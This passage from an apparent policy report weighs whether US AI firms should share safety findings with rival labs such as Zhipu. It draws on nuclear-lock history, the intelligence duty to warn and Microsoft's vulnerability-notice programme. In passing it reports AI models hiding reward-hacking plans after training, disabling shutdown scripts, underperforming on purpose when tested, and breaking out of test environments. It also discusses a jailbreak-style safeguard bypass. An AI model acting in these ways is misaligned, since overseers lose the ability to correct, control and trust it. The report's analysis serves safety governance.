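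*K* may also change with the size of the American lead. In *IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a competition in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In their model, when the prize for winning is high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the competitors is neither too large nor too small. Sheehan opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for work on safety, because he thinks a country that does such work only as a concession will do it badly.

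Even if Chinese researchers would soon discover most techniques anyway, the comparison between *A* and *K* comes out the same, unless the months gained by sharing matter unusually much to the race. Sharing a technique they would have discovered in six months brings forward both the safety benefit and the strategic harm by six months, so less is at stake.

It matters more whether the rival can use the part of a technique that improves capability without the part that improves safety. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would certainly use the first part but has only a one in five chance of using the second. The expected safety benefit falls from 0.25*A* to 0.05*A*, and the technique passes the test only if *K* is less than 2.5 times *A*. A technique whose parts can't be separated is therefore much better to share than one that comes as two separate steps.

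A company that approves techniques one at a time could also share too many unless somebody keeps a running total. Suppose *K* is four times *A*, so that each 2% gain in capability does Americans 0.08*A* of harm. The first technique prevents 0.25*A* of accident loss, far more than the harm it does. If each further technique removes a quarter of the remaining loss, the fifth prevents only about 0.079*A*, slightly less than the harm it does.

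Under the formula, a company can rank findings without considering who will receive them, because *s*/*c* depends only on the finding. But how far down that ranking to share depends on *K*/*A*, which varies by recipient. Americans would lose little strategically if Mistral's models improved, so a company could share far more of the list with Mistral than with Zhipu. Both firms should still receive the findings at the top.

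### Whether safety can be separated from capability

Sheehan's test works only if somebody can measure how much safer and how much more capable a technique makes a model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models, the most recent from 2024, on twelve ability benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They gave most weight to differences between models that appeared across the benchmarks, and the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

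They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the ordinary ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the results below, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
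|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting known tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

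Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could improve its scores on those just by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse. They flattered their users more and knew more about dangerous biology, so a developer cannot rely on general progress to solve those problems.

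These results bear on sharing only indirectly, because Ren and colleagues compared different models. They found that more capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA, but this does not show that a method for raising that score would make a model more capable. The same difference matters for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that it mostly reflects accuracy when used to compare models, with a correlation of 95.5%, but researchers can still use it to compare two ways of improving a single model's confidence estimates.

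A company deciding whether to share the deception repair would need an experiment of that second kind. It could train two copies of a model identically except for the repair, then run the same safety and ability tests on both. The result might not carry over exactly to a Chinese laboratory with different data and fewer chips, but it would be better evidence than an argument about what the repair ought to do.

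Ren and colleagues found that arguments about whether a safety property is separate from general capability are unreliable. People can argue plausibly either way about resistance to hostile inputs, and in the data the answer depended on the benchmark. Resistance to one older set of tricky questions had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks had a negative correlation. This is a reason for caution about the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, which rest on reasoning about each area rather than on measurements.

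The 2024 figures come from models far weaker than current ones, and the study did not cover some kinds of safety work, such as detecting hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. The figures still show that "safety research" is too broad a category for deciding what a rival may see.

### The four example findings

The deception warning easily passes Sheehan's test. It could make a Chinese model much safer if the laboratory acts on it, and it adds almost nothing to the model's capability, so *s*/*c* is very large. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a real example. An AI system discovered how to cheat on the scoring of its programming work and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them instead. Other developers can learn from this not to trust a model merely because it has stopped writing down its bad intentions,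 and the lesson doesn't help them build a more capable model.

If the imaginary company described its training method in full to show where the deception came from, a weaker laboratory might learn how to train a stronger model. The company could leave out most of the method and still name the practice to avoid. Even a brief warning may suggest how advanced the company's models are, as Karnofsky feared, but competitors usually learn that from the models themselves once they are on sale.

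The deception repair is much harder to judge, partly because "2% more capable" can mean different things. In the earlier thirty-step example, the repair made each step only about 3% more likely to succeed, but it raised the chance of finishing the whole task from 21% to 55%, an increase of about 154%. If the repair also halves the accident loss, Americans should share it when *K* is less than about 16 times *A* if capability is measured by success on each step, but only when *K* is less than about a third of *A* if it is measured by success on the whole task.

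An official who worries about long military hacking operations would have good reason to prefer the second measure. One who thinks chip shortages limit Chinese firms more than unreliable models do might prefer the first. Until somebody settles which measure matters, two honest people can apply Sheehan's test to the same repair and reach opposite conclusions. The company could try to reduce the disagreement by looking for a part of the repair that stops the deception without making long tasks more reliable.

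The pathogen test is easier because the company can share its parts separately. A threshold for alarm helps every developer and teaches nobody to make a weapon. The three hundred questions and their answers are riskier to share, since a laboratory could train a model on them or use the scores to guide its progress towards a dangerous ability. A Chinese developer may also need the answer key less than it seems, because the high correlation in the WMDP results means it can often guess from its model's general ability that the model has acquired dangerous knowledge.

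The company may not have to hand over the test. If the Chinese model is open-weight, the company can download it, run the test privately and tell the laboratory the score. For closed models, Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure testing environments that keep the questions private. The Singapore contributors would like such systems to hide the model's weights from the tester and the questions from the developer, but they say this needs much more engineering work before it is practical.

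The safeguard bypass exposes a gap in the formula. It adds nothing to a model's capability, so *c* is zero and the test seems to permit sharing it with the whole world. But criminals could use a published bypass the same day. The condition needs a further cost, *M*, for the misuse that the company should expect if it shares the finding in a particular way:

*sA* > *cK* + *M*.

Publication makes *M* large. Privately telling a developer whose model has the weakness makes *M* much smaller, and only that developer can repair the model. The company should therefore tell only affected developers. That includes Zhipu if the bypass works on its models, unless there is good reason to think Zhipu would leak or exploit the finding. An American startup whose models do not have the weakness has no need to know. For this finding, a recipient's nationality matters at most as a clue to whether it can keep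 a secret.

Whether to share a safety finding does sometimes depend on who would receive it. The Singapore Consensus includes defences against unwanted distillation among its research priorities. If the imaginary company learned how to recognise the fraudulent accounts that firms use to copy its models, it could usefully tell Google but would be foolish to tell the copiers.

### Who classifies a finding

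Developers have usually decided such questions themselves. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane studied how AI researchers tried new ways of sharing work when they worried about its effects. One case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages, with the more capable versions coming later. Developers know the most about their own models, but they also have the most to gain or lose from what others learn.

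Their interests can push them in either direction. Ren and colleagues describe companies that present capability gains as safety gains to look responsible, and researchers who do the same to win grants. They add that people tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. If developers had to release anything labeled as safety research, rivals could therefore get the capability research that advocates of withholding worry about.

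Companies also have other reasons to label a finding sensitive. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that companies typically announce a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. It predicts that leaders of future projects will keep their systems secret for longer because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and perhaps being shut down. The deception warning would embarrass the imaginary company with its customers and regulators. Its managers could withhold the warning by saying that it might help China, and outsiders who had not seen it could not contradict them.

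A government could classify findings instead, but officials who handle military secrets may see the strategic harm of sharing them more clearly than the harm of an accident abroad. Karnofsky imagined an international agency, independent of any one developer, that would monitor dangerous projects and help spread useful safety information. Washington and Beijing would both have to trust such an agency before either let it see the findings that most needed a decision.

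A company that wrongly withholds a repair can still share it later, but it can't take back one it wrongly published, so waiting can be worthwhile when the company may learn something important in the meantime. Suppose again that *K* is four times *A*, and that a repair makes a model 25% safer. There is an 80% chance that it adds 2% to capability, for a net benefit of 0.17*A*, and a 20% chance that it adds 20%, for a net loss of 0.55*A*. Sharing it at once has an expected benefit of about 0.03*A*.

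If three months of experiments would reveal which figure is right, the company could wait and share the repair only if the favorable figure is right. Suppose the benefits and harms of sharing are spread evenly over two years, so that a three-month delay loses an eighth of them. The expected benefit of waiting is then about 0.12*A*, four or five times that of sharing immediately.

This reasoning gives little support for delaying a warning. The company already knows that the deception warning adds almost nothing to capability, so three months of experiments would teach it little about whether to share. Meanwhile, another laboratory might train and release a deceptive model, and nobody can undo that release either, especially if the weights are public.

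Different defaults could therefore suit different findings. A company could publish a warning unless somebody gives a specific reason not to, and hold a repair until it has measured both effects. It could also put an expiry date on every decision to withhold, so managers have to justify the secrecy again as rivals catch up. An outside reviewer could check whether the stated reason is real, but would have to read the finding, which creates another chance of a leak. A leak would be serious for the safeguard bypass but would hardly matter for the deception warning, which is also the finding that managers would most like to hide.

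## What happened when states and firms shared safety information with adversaries

American companies have sent Chinese laboratories so few private safety findings that nobody knows from experience how those laboratories would handle them. Older cases give some evidence. The United States told the Soviet Union how it kept its nuclear weapons locked, and it has warned Iran and Russia about terrorist plots. Microsoft gave Chinese security firms early notice of flaws in its software for years, but in 2025 it cut back what they receive.

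### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by senior commanders. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so if the lock disables the weapon after five wrong attempts, a thief who guesses has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons it kept with allied forces in Europe.

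American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because the threat of retaliation may deter a government but does little to stop a launch the government never ordered. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech. Soviet engineers could learn from the speech that such locks were possible and that the Americans thought them worth having, but they would have to design their own. Soviet weapons later carried locks, though it is hard to tell how much the speech contributed.

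China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. By then American engineers were building the locks deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not easily bypass them, and explaining the lock fully would have revealed something about the warhead. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons with training and equipment but again held back the locks, partly because it feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to ready for use. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to switch their weapons off.

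In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that whether states succeed in sharing safety technology with rivals depends heavily on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple device openly by explaining the principle and letting the other side build its own version. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. To pass that on, engineers from the two countries need close contact and enough trust to discuss the device without revealing the weapon around it.

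RAND draws a similar lesson from the locks. It thinks earlier contact between specialists helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recounts that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. China came late to all of these fields and was eager to learn. But the two countries' weapons laboratories started regular exchanges only in the mid-1990s, and the exchanges collapsed within a few years, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The engineers who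 would have had to explain a modern lock to each other therefore had little time to build trust.

NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official US–China engagement even on civil nuclear security. Specialists still meet unofficially, and met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that the two countries had opened together ten years earlier.

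### What the locks suggest about AI

The deception warning resembles McNaughton's speech. A company can state it in a paragraph, and engineers in Beijing can look for the same problem without meeting anyone from the company.

The deception repair is more like the locks that China asked for. It depends on what the company rewards and which records it uses in the second round of training, and the company's staff may have settled on both by trial and error. If a Chinese laboratory needed weeks of conversation with those staff to make the repair work, it would also learn a lot about how they train models. Sheehan's test, which weighs a gain in safety against a gain in capability, should therefore count what the recipient learns while getting the repair to work, as well as what the repair does.

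Still, AI engineers probably need less contact than warhead designers did. They can publish working code along with a paper.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article, also uses the Cold War example. It proposes that the two countries share how to look for dangers but not the specifics of what they find. They could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, and how to use other models in place of human testers, while keeping secret the particular tricks that worked. They could also discuss how to run a biology trial safely, using harmless experiments in place of dangerous ones, without revealing how experts get a model to help them.

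The article divides safeguards in a similar way. Engineers can discuss a content filter without revealing how they built the model because the filter sits outside it, much as an early lock could be explained without describing the bomb. The article rules out sharing any safeguard that requires access to a model's inner workings. That would exclude the deception repair, which changes the model itself.

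Under this proposal the two countries would exchange methods for finding problems but might never tell each other about a problem they had found. The deception warning describes a finding, so a strict reading would exclude it, even though it reveals almost nothing. The 1962 speech suggests that the rule could be less strict, since McNaughton told the Soviets what the Americans had built but not how to build it.

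Talks also need specialists on both sides. According to the same article, the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. The article suggests including researchers who are close to government but outside it, such as those at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. RAND thinks even modest meetings, in which nobody shares new technical information, could build relationships that matter later. If an American company ever had to explain an urgent flaw to a Chinese laboratory, it would help to know already whom to contact.

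The deception repair differs from a nuclear lock in two important ways. It makes a model more capable, whereas a lock adds nothing to a bomb's power. It is also harder to check. An officer can test a lock by entering wrong codes, but no equally simple test shows that a repaired model has stopped deceiving its testers, because a deceptive model also passes their checks. A Chinese laboratory might therefore adopt the repair, see good results and trust a model that is still deceptive.

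The two cases are more alike in what the recipient wanted. Soviet leaders already had strong reason to stop their own officers from firing without orders, so the Americans did not have to persuade them to care about it. The Chinese government likewise has reason to want AI that stays under its control.

### The American duty to warn

The United States also has a written rule about warning people in danger, including foreigners. Intelligence Community Directive 191, which James Clapper signed in July 2015 as director of national intelligence, binds the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) traces the obligation back at least several decades earlier. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024), officials put more emphasis on sharing such warnings after al-Qaeda's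 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed mostly Kenyans.

ODNI's directive *Duty to Warn* applies when an agency has "credible and specific" information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must then warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The victim can be a person, a group or a place such as a business, and need not be American.

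An agency can waive the duty. The directive gives six examples of good reasons:

- The victim, or the victim's protectors, already know about the threat.
- The victim is in danger only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict.
- The agency reasonably believes that the victim is a terrorist, a direct supporter of terrorists, an assassin, a drug trafficker or someone involved in violent crime.
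- A warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations.
- The information came from a partner government, and a warning would unduly endanger that government's personnel, sources, methods or operations.
- The agency has no reasonable way to warn the victim.

The listed reasons do not include hostility between the victim's government and the United States. Agencies can add other reasons in their own procedures, but if none of the listed ones applies and they doubt whether the threshold is met, they are supposed to warn. Only the victim's own conduct can weaken their claim, which fits the earlier argument that distillation does not cancel the claims of third parties.

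The directive also addresses the problem of managers who hide embarrassing findings. One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty to warn. The agency must record its reasons for not warning someone. An AI company could easily do the same by letting its safety staff decide which findings deserve a warning and requiring someone else to sign a written reason for withholding one.

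An agency protects its sources by writing a short version of the warning that leaves out how it learned of the threat. It can deliver this version anonymously if it has no other way to protect its people and operations.

The directive binds only intelligence agencies and gives nobody a right that a court could enforce, so it does not show that American law already obliges AI companies to warn foreigners. It also covers deliberate violence but not accidents. The deception warning would not meet the threshold, because it concerns a fault that might one day harm people nobody can yet identify. But if the company learned that a gang was using the safeguard bypass to plan an attack that would kill patients at a named hospital in Chengdu, and told an American intelligence agency, the agency would probably have a duty to pass the warning on.

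### The warnings to Iran and Russia

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, at a commemoration for General Qasem Soleimani, whom an American drone had killed four years earlier. The United States had privately warned Iran that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan affiliate, was preparing an attack. The two countries had no diplomatic relations (ClickOrlando, 2024), and American officials were blaming Iran for a rise in attacks on US personnel by the militias it backed (Bertrand, *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack*).

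American officials said the warning was specific enough about the location, and came early enough, that it could have helped Iran stop the attack or reduce casualties, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Israel National News. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) dates the warning to more than a week before the bombing. Iran denied receiving it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (2024). The public evidence therefore comes from American officials, most of them anonymous, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether Iran changed its security plans.

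The Russian case is better documented because part of the warning was public. On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid them for 48 hours. A day earlier the CIA's Moscow station had privately told Russian officials that the plot involved ISIS-K, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). The newspaper's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* reports that the Americans had also named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside the city, as a possible target.

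On 19 March President Putin told the board of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that recent Western statements about possible attacks were provocative. He called them "outright blackmail", meant to intimidate Russians and destabilise their society. Three days later gunmen entered Crocus City Hall and killed 144 people.

The evidence does not establish that Putin's distrust killed the victims. Newsday found little sign that Russia had acted on the warning, but Putin could have mocked it in public while his police took it seriously. Russia's own security services had acknowledged the danger from ISIS-K in the days before the attack. The Americans had also warned of an attack within 48 hours, a period that ended on 9 March, thirteen days before the gunmen arrived. Guards at the hall may well have relaxed after a quiet weekend.

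American officials have distrusted Russian warnings too. In 2011 the FSB told the United States that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a US resident, was a follower of extremist groups. American officials decided he posed no threat there. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. A US government review concluded that officials had failed to follow up the warning adequately.

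Carnegie Council quotes a State Department official who told Reuters that the Russians "typically file spurious requests" about people who are not really terrorists. *Boston Bombing Seen as U.S.-Russian Intelligence Failure* (Earle, 2013) reports that Moscow did not send more information when the Americans asked for it, which did not help its case. If a government has sent many self-serving warnings, others may not believe it when it sends an accurate one.

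### When the recipient does not believe the warning

A warning can be well worth sending even if the recipient will probably ignore it. In a hypothetical case, an attack would kill 100 people, and the police would prevent it half the time if they acted on a warning. If distrust lowered the chance that they acted from one in two to one in ten, the warning would still save five lives on average, down from 25.

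A state or company can warn an adversary without becoming friendly with it. After the Moscow attack, John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, said that the United States had a duty to tell Russia what it knew, but that the two countries would not give each other security assistance. An American company could similarly send Moonshot a warning while supporting chip controls and suing Moonshot for distillation.

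However, the sender may be blamed for the harm it warned about. Moscow kept claiming without evidence that Ukraine could have been involved, and some people online treated the American warning as proof that the United States was behind the attack, a claim that PolitiFact rated false. A company that warned of a flaw in a Chinese model shortly before somebody exploited it could face the same accusation. It would have reason to keep a dated record of what it sent, and perhaps to give a copy to a third party.

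A rival can check an AI company's safety warning more easily than a state can check an adversary's intelligence. A Russian officer could not verify the report about Crocus City Hall without learning how the Americans had got it. If the deception warning describes the experiment to run, engineers at a Chinese laboratory can check whether their own model behaves differently when a task looks like a test, without having to trust the sender.

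A public warning can also reach people even when their officials do not believe it. Anyone in Moscow who read the embassy's alert could decide to stay away from concerts, whatever Putin thought of it. If a company publishes the deception warning, Chinese engineers and the businesses that use their models can act on it even if Beijing dismisses it as fearmongering.

These two cases probably make the United States seem to warn its adversaries more often than it does. The public learns of a warning when an attack follows and an official talks about it, and Newsday points out that nobody outside the agencies can count the threats they knew about but gave no warning of. Media organisations asked for records showing whether American agencies knew of the Saudi plot to kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and say they received no response. Successful warnings may also stay unknown, because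 the attack never happens.

### Microsoft's early notices

Each month Microsoft releases fixes for security flaws in its software. As with the Firefox fixes, attackers can use these to break into computers whose owners have not installed them yet. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) tells selected security firms about the flaws a little earlier, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the fixes come out. Members have received technical details and sometimes *proof-of-concept code*, a small program that shows how to exploit a flaw. This report classes such code as the most usable form of a vulnerability.

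At least a dozen Chinese firms belonged to Microsoft's early-notification programme for cybersecurity flaws in 2025, according to *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. They learned about fixes at least 24 hours before the public. Microsoft had a commercial reason to include them, because its customers in China needed protection as much as anyone else.

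In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. They broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and Beijing denied involvement.

That month Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. A spokesperson said in August that the firms would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fixes. Under Microsoft's current rules, which sort members into four tiers, these firms get general information six hours before the fixes.

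| Tier | Notice before the fixes come out | Open to firms that must report flaws to a government |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | No |
| Validate | Members help test the guidance before release, by invitation | No |

Microsoft sorts firms by their legal obligations rather than their nationality. The relevant obligation here is a 2021 Chinese rule that, according to Claims Journal, requires any company or security researcher who identifies a software flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Even an honest Chinese firm could therefore have to give the state details of a flaw that Microsoft's customers had not yet fixed. Dakota Cary, who studies China at the American security firm SentinelOne, welcomed the restriction because Chinese members plainly have to respond to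 incentives from their government.

The published descriptions don't make clear whether the rule covers a firm that hears of a flaw from Microsoft, since that firm has arguably not "identified" it. They also leave unclear whether the rule covers a safeguard bypass, which is not a fault in ordinary code. An American company would be wise to assume that anything it sends to a Chinese laboratory might be seen by the ministry.

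### What Microsoft could show about a leak

The timing raised suspicions about the programme. Microsoft notified members of the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July. teiss, citing Reuters, reports that some experts thought a member had most likely misused the information.

The dates are consistent with a leak but do not prove one. Hackers might have found the flaws themselves, or obtained details from somebody outside the programme. *Microsoft cuts off China's early access to bug disclosures* reports that Microsoft later admitted its fixes of 8 July were incomplete. Attackers could have studied those fixes and found a way round them, but that would not explain the attempts on 7 July. Microsoft investigated a possible leak, but its spokesperson did not discuss the findings and said only that there were "multiple working theories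 on the cause". The company also did not name the firms it restricted, according to SC Media UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access*.

Earlier cases made a leak easier to believe.

| Year | Flaw | Microsoft's position | Firm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Windows | Accused a Chinese member of breaking its confidentiality agreement | Hangzhou DPtech |
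| 2021 | Exchange email servers | Suspected at least two Chinese members of leaking | None |
| 2025 | SharePoint | Investigated whether members had leaked, without publishing its findings | None |

Microsoft openly accused a particular company only in 2012. Eugenio Benincasa, who analyses Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, said that suspicions about leaks from the programme went back years. He thought Microsoft probably felt pressure to act in 2025 because China's cyber operations were attracting unprecedented attention. The restriction shows that Microsoft considered the risk too high, but it does not establish that a Chinese member leaked information.

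A company can reasonably stop sending exploit code to a recipient without proof that the recipient is untrustworthy, since it cannot wait for a court to decide each case. But cutting off the riskiest members may leave much of the risk in place. In a hypothetical programme of 100 firms, twelve each have a 2% chance of leaking a given flaw and the other 88 each have a 0.5% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one firm leaks is about 50%. Cutting off the twelve lowers it to about 36%. Each remaining firm is only a quarter as likely to leak as each of the twelve, but there are many more of them. This is another reason to tell only the developers whose models have the weakness about the safeguard bypass.

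The restriction also hurts defenders. If a Chinese security firm needs twelve hours to build protection against a flaw, 24 hours' notice lets it finish twelve hours before the fixes come out. With six hours' notice, its customers wait for that protection until six hours after the fixes come out, and perhaps longer if the firm has only a general description of the flaw. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details but called cybersecurity a common challenge that countries should address together.

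### A notice to a rival is harder to limit

Microsoft's arrangement shows that a company can vary how much it tells a distrusted recipient, and when, without cutting it off. The firms Microsoft restricted still get something close to a warning, but only other firms get the code that demonstrates the flaw. An AI company could handle the safeguard bypass the same way, telling every developer what kind of trick defeats its model but giving only some of them the passage itself.

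But Microsoft repairs its own software, and the members of its programme only protect customers until those customers install the repair. A vague notice to a Chinese member therefore delays some protection but not the repair. A weakness in Zhipu's model is different because only Zhipu can correct the original model. If its engineers can't find the weakness from a general description, the people the model endangers stay exposed.

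Microsoft can also send its notices only hours before it releases the fixes, after which the secret loses much of its value. A company that sends Zhipu the bypass has no fixed release date to plan around. The Chinese government might learn of the bypass within two days, while Zhipu takes weeks to repair its model, and in the meantime the same text could also work on American models.

The company can reduce this danger by repairing its own model first and giving Google, Mistral and the other affected developers time to repair theirs. It could then send Zhipu the passage, subject to any licence it needs. By that point the passage would be of little use against anyone else's current models. People who depend on Zhipu's model would wait longest for protection, so the company would need to set a deadline for the other developers and notify Zhipu when it passes, even if some have not finished.

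## Whether Chinese developers act on safety findings

Sending Zhipu the safeguard bypass helps people only if Zhipu repairs its model. Little is recorded about private warnings to Chinese laboratories, but some evidence shows how they respond to published findings. Chinese officials and researchers seem to pick up Western warnings quickly. But Chinese developers publish few test results of their own, and some of their models have failed against tricks that had been public for years.

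### Western warnings in Chinese policy

On 14 September 2026, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the third version of its guidance on AI risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. It also lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or obtain computer access without permission.

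The committee gives three examples, which it attributes to unnamed industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Some noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of a test environment and into outside computers to improve their scores. The last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. If the committee meant that attack, an American company's account of its own accident reached Chinese national guidance in about two months.

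Chinese officials have also heard about such accidents from Chinese scientists. On 30 September Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote in a newspaper for Communist Party officials that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists have confirmed that people can control it. He cited the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic had controlling their agents.

The new framework is only guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it recommends that developers check a model's safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe the training. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect these companies' training data and algorithms, and some services must pass a security assessment before launch. A laboratory that trains a deceptive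 model and uses it only internally could fall outside most of these rules.

The guidance may become stricter over time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the previous version could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. But according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's internet regulator has not rushed to pass new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and has used yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence.

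China has tightened its rules under foreign criticism before. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to children and set up a national ethics committee. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* notes that many of China's rules now match European and American ones, "at least on paper". Gene editing was an easier case than AI, because few Chinese companies were making money from editing embryos.

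### What Chinese laboratories test and adopt

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, tested 18 language models in July 2025 for seven kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. It set two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception, and the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* notes that these results mirror what leading American developers have found.

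The evaluation shows that Chinese scientists can test for the dangers that worry American laboratories. It is weaker evidence about companies, because a state institute ran the tests and developers do not have to act on the results.

Another state body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), works more closely with companies. In 2025 it published test results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and found that most of the coding models lacked safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In 2026 it invited companies to register for a new round of tests, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its benchmark now covers deception and loss of control, though its 2025 report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

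ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that CAICT's staff cite foreign research, including a German research centre's study of jailbreaks and an international list of weaknesses in language models. Chinese scientists are also publishing more safety research of their own. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, and a later count found that monthly output rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

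In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. But METR found that twelve companies had published a full safety policy by late 2025, and none were Chinese. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new top-level unit at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but most of the work the article lists is gathering, generating and cleaning training data.

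At least one Chinese developer has clearly adopted a published Western safety method. In 2022 Anthropic described *constitutional AI*, in which a model judges answers against written principles and the developer trains it on those judgements. Two years later, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on the V3 model that it had used this approach, with V3's own votes on answers as the feedback. It reported better results on subjective evaluations, which mostly measure how much people like the answers.

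DeepSeek read and used the safety research, as supporters of sharing would hope. But the benefit it reported was a more attractive product, which is what RAND fears when Americans publish dual-use methods.

### How often Chinese developers publish test results

The July 2026 annual report from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based research group, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year (cited in Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

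A second count, by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, looks far worse. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available at or before launch (The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*).

| | Concordia AI | SemiAnalysis |
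|---|---|---|
| Unit | Developers | Model releases |
| Sample | 10 | 857, from nine companies |
| Period | About one year | 2021 to September 2026 |
| What counts | Results reported alongside any release | A specific result for a named model |
| Share | 50% | 3.6% |

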